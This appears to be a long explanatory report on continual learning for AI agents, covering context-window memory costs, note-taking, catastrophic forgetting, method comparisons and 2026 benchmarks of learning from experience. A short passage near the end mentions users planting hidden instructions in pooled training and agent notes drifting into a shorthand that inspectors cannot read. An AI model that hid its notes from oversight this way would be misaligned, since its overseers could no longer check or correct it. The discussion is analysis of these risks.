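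DeepSeek says that with a million tokens of context, its cache is about 2% of the size of a common standard design's, which matches Llama 3 70B in heads, head dimension and precision. If the ratio holds at greater lengths, a model with as many layers as Llama would need about 6.6 kilobytes per token, or 51 gigabytes for the clerk's six months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes further savings from sharing keys and values between layers and storing the main cache at four bits per number.

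### Does a model use a long window well?

Amodei told Patel that longer context was "an engineering and inference problem" that did not require new research. He said developers had to train models on longer inputs and then find room for the cache. Patel pointed out that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but stayed roughly that size for the next two years, and that people found models got worse as the window filled. Amodei said this may happen when a developer offers a longer window than the model was trained on. He acknowledged that training on long inputs might be harder, and Patel suggested one reason is that the same computing power covers fewer examples when inputs are longer.

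DeepSeek's figures support Amodei on memory. At a million tokens, its larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs, and 27% of the computation for each new token. Going from one million tokens to 7.8 million is a 7.8-fold increase, much smaller than the 64-fold increase from 2,000 to 128,000.

There is less evidence that models can make good use of so much text. DeepSeek reports that its model performs well at a million tokens, beating Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks, but this is the company's own account. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Hope, an experimental design from Google researchers that scored above 90% on the BABILong test with 10 million tokens of text. BABILong scatters a few facts through a long document and asks questions that require combining them. However, Hope had extra training for this test. A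 model can also work out from a question what to look for, whereas the clerk has to notice for herself that an invoice in June contradicts a phone call in February.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, tested agents on chains of connected tasks in simulated web applications. In a copy of Gmail, for example, the agent had to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular email, with the whole history kept in one conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has a context window of a million tokens, completed 47% of single tasks but only 7% of three-task chains. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, completed 70% of single tasks and 30% of three-task chains. The researchers concluded that the agents were limited more by their ability to use a long history than by the room they had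 to store it.

These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. If errors were independent, an agent that succeeds at 47% of single tasks would complete about 10% (0.47³) of three-task chains, and one that succeeds at 70% would complete about 34%. Both results are close to these predictions, so ordinary mistakes could explain most of the decline. Both models also date from 2025.

Another experiment with Hope provides better evidence that pieces of material in a context window can interfere with each other. The researchers taught a model based on Llama 3 to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, one after the other in the same context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost its ability to translate the first language after it was taught the second. It regained nearly all of that ability when the researchers added components whose weights keep changing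 during use, at several speeds. New employees also often have to learn something new without losing what they learned before, for example when a firm replaces its accounting software but a few old customers stay on the previous system.

### Must experience be compressed?

Patel doubts that a cache that grows with each day's work is the right way to store experience. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he argues that people reduce what they observe to intuitions and general knowledge, which helps them handle new cases. He says the few people who can recall random tables of numbers years later find it hard to understand abstractions and metaphors because they remember so much detail.

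He supports this by comparing how much a model stores per token in its weights and in its cache. Llama 3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and its weights take up 1.12 trillion bits, an average of 0.075 bits per token. Its cache takes up about 35 million times as much per token. The table applies these figures to the clerk.

| Form of the clerk's six months | Size |
|---|---|
| Plain text, at about 4 bytes per token | 31 megabytes |
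| Key-value cache of Llama 3 70B | 2.56 terabytes |
| Cache with the same number of layers and DeepSeek's compression | 51 gigabytes |
| Weights, at Llama 3's average for pretraining | 73 kilobytes |

If the weights stored the six months at pretraining's average rate, they would retain about as much data as a 12,000-word document contains. A developer could use more of the weights for one clerk's experience, since the average covers a lot of repetitive web text. But the figure shows that pretraining keeps mostly what many texts have in common. It tends to lose details such as how one supplier handles tax, which might come up only a dozen times in the clerk's records.

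Patel makes a good case for compressing experience, but the compression doesn't have to happen in the weights. DeepSeek compresses entries in the cache, and a person who writes a summary compresses experience into notes. Patel grants that researchers already have several working ways to shrink the cache, and he doubts that the network's design is the main obstacle. He suspects the harder problem is deciding how to change the weights based on one session.

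### Can a network learn to keep learning by imitation?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a more fundamental objection to relying on the context window. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a program that learns an Atari game from scratch, improving over a million steps as its weights change. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is trained to predict the program's moves, and then its own weights are fixed. Byrnes thinks the transformer could copy a beginner or an expert, but couldn't keep improving as the program would. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce in its temporary activity everything that a different learning algorithm does to a different network over millions of updates. He says a transformer can't do this, though an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could.

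Pretraining on human text is also imitation, so Byrnes thinks the same applies to imitating people. A language model can imitate someone who has spent a month learning the basics of an established branch of mathematics, because its training data already cover the subject. He doesn't expect it to imitate someone who spends years developing a new field.

Byrnes proposes a test in the discussion below the essay. A developer would remove everything about linear algebra from the training data, then put textbooks on the subject into the context window and ask questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts the model would fail. It passes each token through a limited number of layers, and he thinks those layers would have to work out the idea of a matrix, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors, from scratch every time. A student is also baffled at first, but her brain changes over the weeks,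 so the same page makes sense later.

One commenter replied that a model that finds a good explanation of a matrix can write it into the context window and build on it when producing later tokens. Reinforcement learning might train the model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes answered that the textbooks are already full of explanations, and that a model's own text just makes the textbook longer. Nobody has run the experiment, and the commenter agreed that models of the time would probably fail it.

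How much this matters to employers depends on how often work requires concepts that are new to the model. The clerk has to learn the wholesaler's suppliers and customers, but pretraining already covers invoices, discounts and sales tax. Byrnes himself says a system that has read billions of lines of code needn't learn anything new to do METR's eight-hour programming tasks. His argument is stronger for research, and for companies with private systems so old and tangled that understanding one part requires understanding ten others.

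### What notes keep and lose

As plain text, the clerk's six months of experience would take up less space than a few photographs, so an agent could keep the whole record on disk. But it cannot read the whole record every morning. If it writes 500 tokens of notes a day, it will have 65,000 tokens after six months, which fit easily into current context windows but are 120 times shorter than the full record.

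The automatic summaries of long sessions are similarly short. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, they can turn hours of work into a few thousand tokens that preserve the main decisions, the files changed and the tasks still to do. Developers also train agents to summarize their own work. In the Context-Folding method, an agent handles each subtask in a separate branch and brings back only a short summary, so it needs a window about a tenth as large.

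Summaries keep what seemed important when the agent wrote them. If a supplier's invoice in March has an unfamiliar bank account number, the agent may reasonably record only that it paid the invoice. When someone discovers a fraud in June, the summary lacks the number they need. The Berkeley researchers blame a similar loss for some failures on their longer chains of web tasks, where the software summarized the agents' earlier steps and left out exact details of the page. An agent that has kept the full record can look up the March invoice, but only once it has a reason to check it.

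Notes also accumulate errors. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that text memories fill up with unverified material and that each addition helps less than the one before. In their example, an agent that calculates statistics from a company's computer logs fails after an update renames a field. A simple memory system would record only the failure, so the agent would have to work out a solution again each time. They would instead have the agent write a small program that reads the new format, test it, and save it only if it passes.

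The same method would work for the supplier that quotes prices without tax. A program that adds the tax and has been tested against old invoices is more reliable than a reminder, because it works even when the agent doesn't think to check. A program that decides which late-paying customer deserves another week would be much harder to write.

Models could also get better at using notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training a model to write notes during one task and rewarding it for how much the notes help with later tasks. The notes should be irrelevant to some of the later tasks, so that the model learns when to ignore them. Training should also penalize long notes, or they will eventually outgrow the window. The essay warns that the model might develop a dense shorthand that people can hardly read, and it reports no experiment.

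### Why new training damages old skills

If neither the window nor notes can hold what the clerk has learned, a developer could train the model on her records. The danger is catastrophic forgetting. A very small network shows how it happens. Suppose the network has two weights and computes

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The first task is to produce 2 when both inputs are 1. If the weights start at zero, training raises both equally until *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1. The second task is to produce 2 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. Since *w*₂ has no effect on the output here, training changes only *w*₁ and raises it to 2. The network now does the second task perfectly but outputs 3 on the first.

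The network had enough capacity for both tasks. The weights *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 0 solve them, and training on both together would have found this solution. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out that real networks that forget when they learn two tasks in turn typically do well when they train on both at once, so lack of capacity is not usually the cause. The model can lose its French because training on the clerk's invoices does nothing to preserve abilities that the invoices don't require.

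One remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2026) found that replaying a small proportion of old examples was a better use of computing power than making the model larger, but replaying a high proportion was a worse one. Replay also requires suitable old data, which a customer who adapts someone else's model may not have.

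### Eight methods on one small model

The *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* study, published in July 2026, is an unusually direct comparison of the places where a model can store lessons. The researchers started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion weights, and gave it a series of stages to learn from. They applied eight methods:

| Method | What changes | How it learns |
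|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions | A language model reviews failures, rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | A file of advice | A language model adds, keeps or drops items after each batch of attempts |
| SFT | All weights | Training on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Training that also keeps the model close to its version from the previous stage |
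| GRPO | All weights | Reinforcement learning that compares eight attempts at each problem |
| SDPO | All weights | Training to prefer the model's higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones |
| Cartridges | A small trained cache | Condensing the new material into the equivalent of 2,048 tokens, with the original weights fixed |
| In-place TTT | Some weights | Adjusting them while the model reads an input, then resetting them |

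After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every stage, including those still to come. The results form a forgetting matrix, where *R*(*i*, *j*) is the accuracy on stage *j* after training on stage *i*, and *R*(0, *j*) is the accuracy before any training. With *K* stages, they define

backward transfer = average of *R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*), for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1

forward transfer = average of *R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*), for *k* from 2 to *K*

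Backward transfer is negative if later training damaged earlier skills. Forward transfer is positive if earlier training helped with a stage the model had not yet reached. The matrix below is an invented example:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| After stage 1 | 60% | 32% | 50% |
| After stage 2 | 55% | 65% | 52% |
| After stage 3 | 50% | 45% | 70% |

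By the end, accuracy has fallen by 10 points on stage 1 and by 20 on stage 2, so backward transfer is −15. Accuracy on stages 2 and 3 was 2 points above its starting level just before training on each stage began, so forward transfer is +2.

The model first learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA learned finance quickly, and its score rose by almost 40%, but it lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE was only slightly steadier. SDFT and SDPO both finished above their starting scores in finance and biology, and SDFT was the only method that ended at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed level or declined.

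Some of the forgetting may have been superficial. Each subject required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. Instructions rewritten for biology could therefore ruin a finance score without the model losing any knowledge of finance. The experiment was also harsher than office work would need to be, because it carried only the latest instructions forward, whereas an employer could save a separate set for each kind of work.

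The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from late 2025 and early 2026 to find facts that had changed and facts that had not. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answers. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Its search scored instructions only on changed facts. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on changed facts by an average of only 1.6 points, but without the same damage to unchanged ones.

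The appendix reports a different result for SDFT. Many of the supposed changes were only edits to wording or formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers below a threshold. When the researchers removed the doubtful changes and allowed partial credit, the damage to unchanged facts disappeared, but SFT and SDFT still did not learn the new facts. GRPO and SDPO each scored about 0.22 on the final set of changes, and the untrained model in the SDPO comparison scored 0.17. Reinforcement learning therefore still did slightly better on changed facts in the improved test. Even the best methods scored low on material that a clerk would look up.

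In another experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Its accuracy started at about 50%, no better than chance. With SDFT, accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, while with Cartridges it stayed at 55 to 58%. GRPO made the model worse, probably because share prices are so noisy that it was often rewarded for bad reasoning. ACE fitted past years but failed on future ones. The researchers tested only 50 reports per year, so SDFT's final score amounts to 31 correct answers, six more than expected by chance, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

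**Chains of web tasks.** On the Gmail tasks, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-task chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained the 8-billion-weight model on larger models' successful runs, raising its success on three-task chains from zero to 40%. Both improvements shrank on longer chains, and even the trained model completed only 6.7% of ten-task chains. Because the small model learned from larger models' successes, this result is little evidence that it could learn from its own mistakes.

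The researchers conclude that changing the prompt is not enough in most of these situations and that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. The results support the second conclusion, but the evidence for any ranking of the methods is limited, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a definitive one. Frontier models can be far larger than Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek's larger V4 model, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights, about 200 times as many. A stronger model should be better at following a long playbook and may forget less in training. The researchers also turned off Qwen's extended reasoning, and each training stage lasted no more than an hour.

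### Retraining every few weeks

A developer could use the context window, notes and weights together. If it retrained the clerk's model every month on the work the model had done, the window would need to hold only what had happened since the last update. That is about 1.3 million tokens, which some current models can take. Notes could preserve anything the training missed.

The difficulty is learning enough from a month's work. Cursor, a coding tool, already retrains its autocomplete model on whether users accept its suggestions. But the Dwarkesh Podcast essay notes that Cursor has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from, all serving the same objective. At 100 invoices a day, the clerk handles 13,000 in six months, and Cursor receives that many requests in about three seconds. Patel knows of no released system that learns different things for different users in this way.

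Patel is more hopeful about self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context window acts as the teacher, and the same model without the session is the student. The student attempts some work, and training adjusts its weights to bring the probabilities it gives to each token closer to the teacher's. This requires no outside score, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. Patel expects this to concentrate the update on what helps with the work, whereas training the model to repeat the transcript would make it memorize the uneventful days too.

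Self-distillation can transfer only what the teacher learned from its context window. If the teacher can't learn from 7.8 million tokens of invoices to spot a wrong one as the clerk does, the student won't learn to either. The Berkeley comparison doesn't settle how well the method works, because its version of SDFT used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, without the new material in its window.

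Patel's other, more speculative idea is that a model could build simulations of a user's work and practise in them overnight. He cites EfficientZero, which can probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each has played for two hours. It can do this because it also plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work with someone for a week, receive a thumbs up and then train on what it had learned.

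Retraining every few weeks would count as continual learning in the strict sense, provided the developer trained on experience from use and the model kept its earlier abilities. The definition requires repeated updates but sets no minimum frequency. Retraining would also count as learning on the job only if the model learned the lessons of the particular workplace. If a developer pooled the records of 100,000 clerks, the wholesaler's would make up 0.001% of the data. The next model would probably be better at accounts in general but still not know which of the wholesaler's suppliers leaves out tax. To teach the model such details, the developer would have to give the wholesaler its own version of the weights or rely on notes.

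### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Running separate weights for each customer is expensive. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, which takes the same time whether it serves one user or many. Providers therefore process many users' requests together. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a chip running DeepSeek V3 is underused unless it works on more than 2,400 sequences at once. A single user with personal weights could need over 100 times as much computing power for each token. The increase is less than 2,400-fold partly because DeepSeek V3 uses only some of its weights for each token, so a chip serving one person has fewer to read.

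A large firm with thousands of agents could fill its own batches, but the wholesaler could not. But the estimate assumes that every weight has to change. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trained correction to each large table of weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has two narrow tables totaling 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many. A provider can run the shared weights for everyone and apply each customer's correction separately. The Berkeley researchers used rank-32 adapters to train their small model on the web tasks, so adapters can hold at least some useful skill.

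Privacy is another reason. Lin and colleagues note that privacy rules and confidentiality often prevent a provider from collecting customers' data for central training. The wholesaler's records include what its customers owe and which of them pay late, and a competitor may use the same model. Training is also hard to undo. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an operator can delete a harmful document from an external store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

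Patel expects developers to press customers to share their data anyway, perhaps by offering discounts to those who agree and withholding the best models from those who refuse. He also thinks employers will worry about becoming dependent on one supplier, because switching models would mean losing an assistant with months of experience. Written notes are easier to move. The wholesaler could give the same files to a competing model, although that model might not use them as well.

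Safety testing is also simpler when every customer gets the same weights that the developer tested before release. Stephanie Chan, an AI researcher, says in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many methods of evaluating models and training them to behave well assume a single unchanging model. Patel asks how a developer that pools lessons from users would stop a user from planting a hidden instruction. He thinks monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense than a single test before release if models changed every day. He uses this to argue against fixing safety rules in law now, but it could equally support rules that require testing after each major update.

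Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that fixed weights had made the problem easier because every copy of an agent was, in effect, the same person. He said that continual learning would bring new problems, and he doubted that it was necessary. He suggested that forgoing it, possibly through an international agreement, might be one way to make AI safe, and said the idea was at least not "dead on arrival". But he told Patel the same month that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

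Countries would give up little by accepting such an agreement if long context windows and notes provide most of what an employee learns. Otherwise, every signatory would have a strong incentive to cheat. Even without weight updates, an agent with six months of notes may act differently from the one its developer tested. Inspectors could at least read the notes, unless training had turned them into a shorthand that people can't understand.

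## Tests of whether models with fixed weights learn from experience

Notes and long context windows can replace an employee's experience only if an agent works better with them than without them. This is hard to test, because a strong model may do well from the start, and its scores may rise because later tasks are easier. Several tests published in 2026 deal with these problems in different ways. All of them kept the weights fixed, so the agents could improve only through their context windows or notes.

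### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model little more than that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to experiment to find out what each key does and what completes a level. The first level of each game is easy, and later ones combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

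The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. In this sense, the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

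The score on a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is the number a typical successful human needed. There is a small bonus for beating *h*. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels the last counts five times as much as the first. An agent that plays three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. An agent that finishes the game but takes twice as many actions throughout scores 25%. A middling score can therefore come from slow learning or from learning that stops halfway.

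In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the private games used for testing commercial models. By 24 July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's tools for managing its context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with those tools, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

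### What raised the scores

Models may have become faster at learning within a game. The software around them may also have let them remember more of the game, or they may have practised on similar games in training. These explanations have different implications for paid work, and the published scores only partly distinguish between them.

The easiest effect to measure is that of the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model sees at each step. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the private games, and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead,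 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the model and the games were the same, so the improvement must have come from the harness.

Astra's score also rose with OpenAI's context management, from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in that harness with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. A model that isn't reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game itself.

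The result is still real even though it relied on better context management. An employee who forgot her plans after every keystroke would learn slowly too, and an employer would use whichever harness worked best. The effect of better context management also means that the very low scores in March understated how well models could learn within a session.

Comparing models in the same harness removes this effect. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Astra may have scored 55 points higher because it works out unfamiliar rules faster, or because the rules were more familiar to it. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

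The foundation takes the second possibility seriously, warning that a developer could have a model generate many lookalike games, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. It believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests, which used static grid puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the model's reasoning matched each number in the puzzles to the right colour, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. To make this kind of training harder with *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers chose mechanics for the private games that overlap little with those of the public ones.

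They also had evidence that a method tuned to some games can fail on others. One specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra did well across the whole private set, so a few memorized tricks probably don't explain its score. Broad practice on invented games still could, though people also bring years of video game experience to the test. Whether the score depends on such practice matters to an employer, because it is easy to generate practice games but hard to generate practice versions of a particular wholesaler's accounts office.

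Even on the most generous interpretation, these tests show learning over only a short period. The designers intended people to finish each game within about 20 minutes, and a model's notes last for only one game. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra also cost far more than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

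### Ten attempts at a card game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests learning over a longer period. Earthborne Rangers is a little-known, mostly card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch uses once. An agent plays it ten times. The first eight attempts are practice, and the agent's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of the last two. It has to discover the objectives itself. The software has to summarize the history several times in each attempt, so the agent must write down any details it will need later.

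When Epoch launched the test in July 2026, scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play. Epoch then added a direct measure of learning, which is the score in the ten-attempt run minus the score in a separate run of only two attempts, where the agent knows it has to do its best immediately. At the end of July, no model scored higher with ten attempts than with two. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Developers had released better models in the meantime, and Epoch says these also took better notes.

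GPT-6 Astra's score jumped when it discovered a card that let it avoid most of the game's problems with fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch considered using the card legitimate but banned it in September to measure broad improvement in play rather than the discovery of a single trick. In a real job, though, a discovery like that could be the most valuable thing a new employee learns.

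Epoch also paid 15 people to play under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each. Two dropped out early, and the best of the others achieved all 21 objectives. In final performance, the leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. Learning is harder to compare because nobody can erase a person's memory and have them start again. Epoch therefore measures human learning by subtracting the score of the first two attempts from that of the last two. This may exaggerate how much people improved, because they knew their early attempts would not count.

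In an outside audit, Generality Labs found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. It suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to know whether models do this unprompted, but it agrees that a better set-up might produce more learning. The details of the memory software affect the scores. Summarizing before the context window was nearly full raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9.

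### Gain: the difference experience makes

In June 2026, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made the comparison with a fresh start the basis of a whole benchmark. It has six sequences of problems from different fields:

| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing issues in a codebase | 19 | How the repository is organized | Using few steps |
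| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | An accurate list of channels |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | How studies differ in their definitions and patients | Accurate estimates |
| Querying a database | 40 | What its obscure names and formats mean | Using few queries |
| Playing poker | 120 | The weaknesses of a predictable opponent | Profit |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How each store's sales grow | Accurate forecasts |

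The problems in each sequence share a structure that the agent is not told about and could not have learned in pretraining. The agent has to be able to infer this structure from earlier problems and use it on later ones. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that a worker with a memory ought to improve at it. Asawa and colleagues could not build such sequences from existing benchmarks because the problems in those benchmarks are usually unrelated, so a strong model can do well without learning from earlier problems.

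Their measure of learning is

gain = reward with experience − reward of the same system starting fresh

for each problem. A hard problem lowers both rewards, so difficulty largely cancels out.

In the database task, the agent answers questions about product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and column names such as "vrf" are hard to interpret. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. Suppose that on the tenth question a fresh copy needs 12 queries and the experienced agent needs 3, and both answer correctly. Their rewards are 3/15 = 0.2 and 12/15 = 0.8, so the gain from experience is 0.6. Halfway through the sequence, tables get new names and some columns change format. If the experienced agent then uses 13 queries on a question because it trusts its old notes, while a fresh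 copy again needs 12, its reward is 2/15, or 0.13, and its gain is −0.07.

To combine the six tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (average with experience − average fresh) / (maximum − average fresh)

If the agent averages 0.56 with experience and 0.2 without it, and the maximum is 1, its normalized gain is 0.36/0.8, or 45%.

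The current leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* covers 12 systems. On its reward scale, 0 is GPT-5.4's score when it starts every problem fresh, and 1 is the maximum.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30.43 |
| In-context learning | GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.241 | $38.60 |
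| In-context learning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.183 | 0.195 | $49.62 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.132 | 0.182 | $31.53 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
| In-context learning | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.092 | 0.155 | $7.60 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 0.057 | 0.120 | $27.21 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.003 | 0.081 | $13.32 |
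| In-context learning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.076 | 0.036 | $15.23 |

Every system gained something from experience, and the best gained about a quarter of the maximum. That figure may understate their success, because nobody knows how close to the maximum a perfect learner could get, especially at poker. Snorkel AI says that work to measure human performance on some of the tasks is under way.

Gains varied widely between tasks. On one of the six, GPT-5.4 with in-context learning earned a total reward of 46.2, compared with 19.8 starting fresh. ACE, the file of advice from the Berkeley comparison, gained only 0.02 on the same task. The top system, Sonnet 4.6 with in-context learning, learned most about furniture sales and radio signals. It gained very little in poker, the clinical studies or the codebase. Experts had judged the clinical studies learnable, but the agents seemed to rely on misleading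 correlations. An agent that starts fresh can read the codebase again, so experience may add less there.

### Why the full record beat dedicated memory

In-context learning here means keeping the whole conversation in the context window for as long as it fits. It ranked first in the table, ahead of systems built to manage memory. When both used Sonnet 4.6, it gained more than the notepad, a method in which the model keeps rewriting a set of structured notes. ACE cost more than three times as much as in-context learning with GPT-5.4 and gained less than half as much.

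Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, is a partial exception. With GPT-5.4, it had a higher gain than in-context learning but a lower reward. This is possible because Mem0 did worse when it started fresh, so it had more room to improve. The difference in gain is also small compared with the uncertainty that Asawa and colleagues reported for both systems in June.

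The short sequences probably favour the full record. With 12 to 120 problems, a model can keep most or all of its history, so a summary mainly loses information. The wholesaler's clerk would have 7.8 million tokens of experience after six months, too many to fit in current context windows. The result is evidence that today's memory systems discard useful material, but it doesn't establish that a long window would be enough for a job.

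Asawa and colleagues also separated gains on the first problem after each change in the environment, where only older lessons could help, from gains on the problems that followed, where the agent had new feedback. In-context learning and Claude Code adapted quickly to new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad was the best at carrying old lessons across a change, but slower to pick up new ones. GPT-5.4 with in-context learning carried over almost nothing. In a common failure, the agent reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite feedback that its answers were wrong.

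This leaderboard has no models newer than spring 2026. Learning on Epoch's card game improved noticeably between July and October, so newer models might do better here too.

### Learning from corrections at a bank

Deployed agents often find out afterwards whether they did the right thing, such as when a customer complains or a colleague corrects a form. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether an agent could learn from such feedback by writing rules for itself. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory service they tested.

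The agent handled 97 requests from simulated bank customers, and succeeded if the bank's records ended up correct. It went through the full set of requests four times. In every condition it could search about 700 policy documents, so it always had access to the written policy it needed. After each conversation, one version of the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. Another also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. The agent then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up in later conversations. In a further experiment, each of the two models could read the other's finished set of rules but not add to it.

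| Average success rate | No memory | Told only success or failure | Given corrections | Reading the other model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large succeeded at 9 of the 97 requests in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23 in the next three. Sonnet 5 rose from 26 to 48. Neither model improved without memory. Correcting failures therefore helped, but less than an employer might hope. Mistral Large still failed at 74 requests in the fourth round, although it had been given the correct actions after each earlier failure, up to three times for the same request.

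Transfer between models is useful because a company that changes supplier could keep what its agents have learned, and a cheap model could use rules written by a better one. Mistral Large did much better with Sonnet 5's rules than it did on average with corrections. Part of that advantage exists because Sonnet 5's rules were complete from the start, while Mistral Large began with none. A fairer comparison is with Mistral Large's fourth round, when it succeeded at 24% of requests.

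One objection is that the agent was storing answers to a test it would take again. Tablan and colleagues reply that each conversation went differently, that the agent had to recognize when a rule applied, and that a different model could use the rules. The first two points partly answer the objection. The third adds little, because the second model faced the same 97 requests, and a list of answers would have helped it too.

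One of Tablan and colleagues' results supports the objection. By the later requests in the first round, the agent had already written rules about most of the others, yet it did about as well on that round as an agent with no memory. The researchers suggest that each request depended on its own particular rule. If so, the agent got better at situations it had already met, but not at banking in general. Many office jobs consist largely of recurring situations, so this could still save an employer a lot of work. But the experiment ran each condition only once, in one field, and its feedback was always correct and immediate.

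### When the work changes

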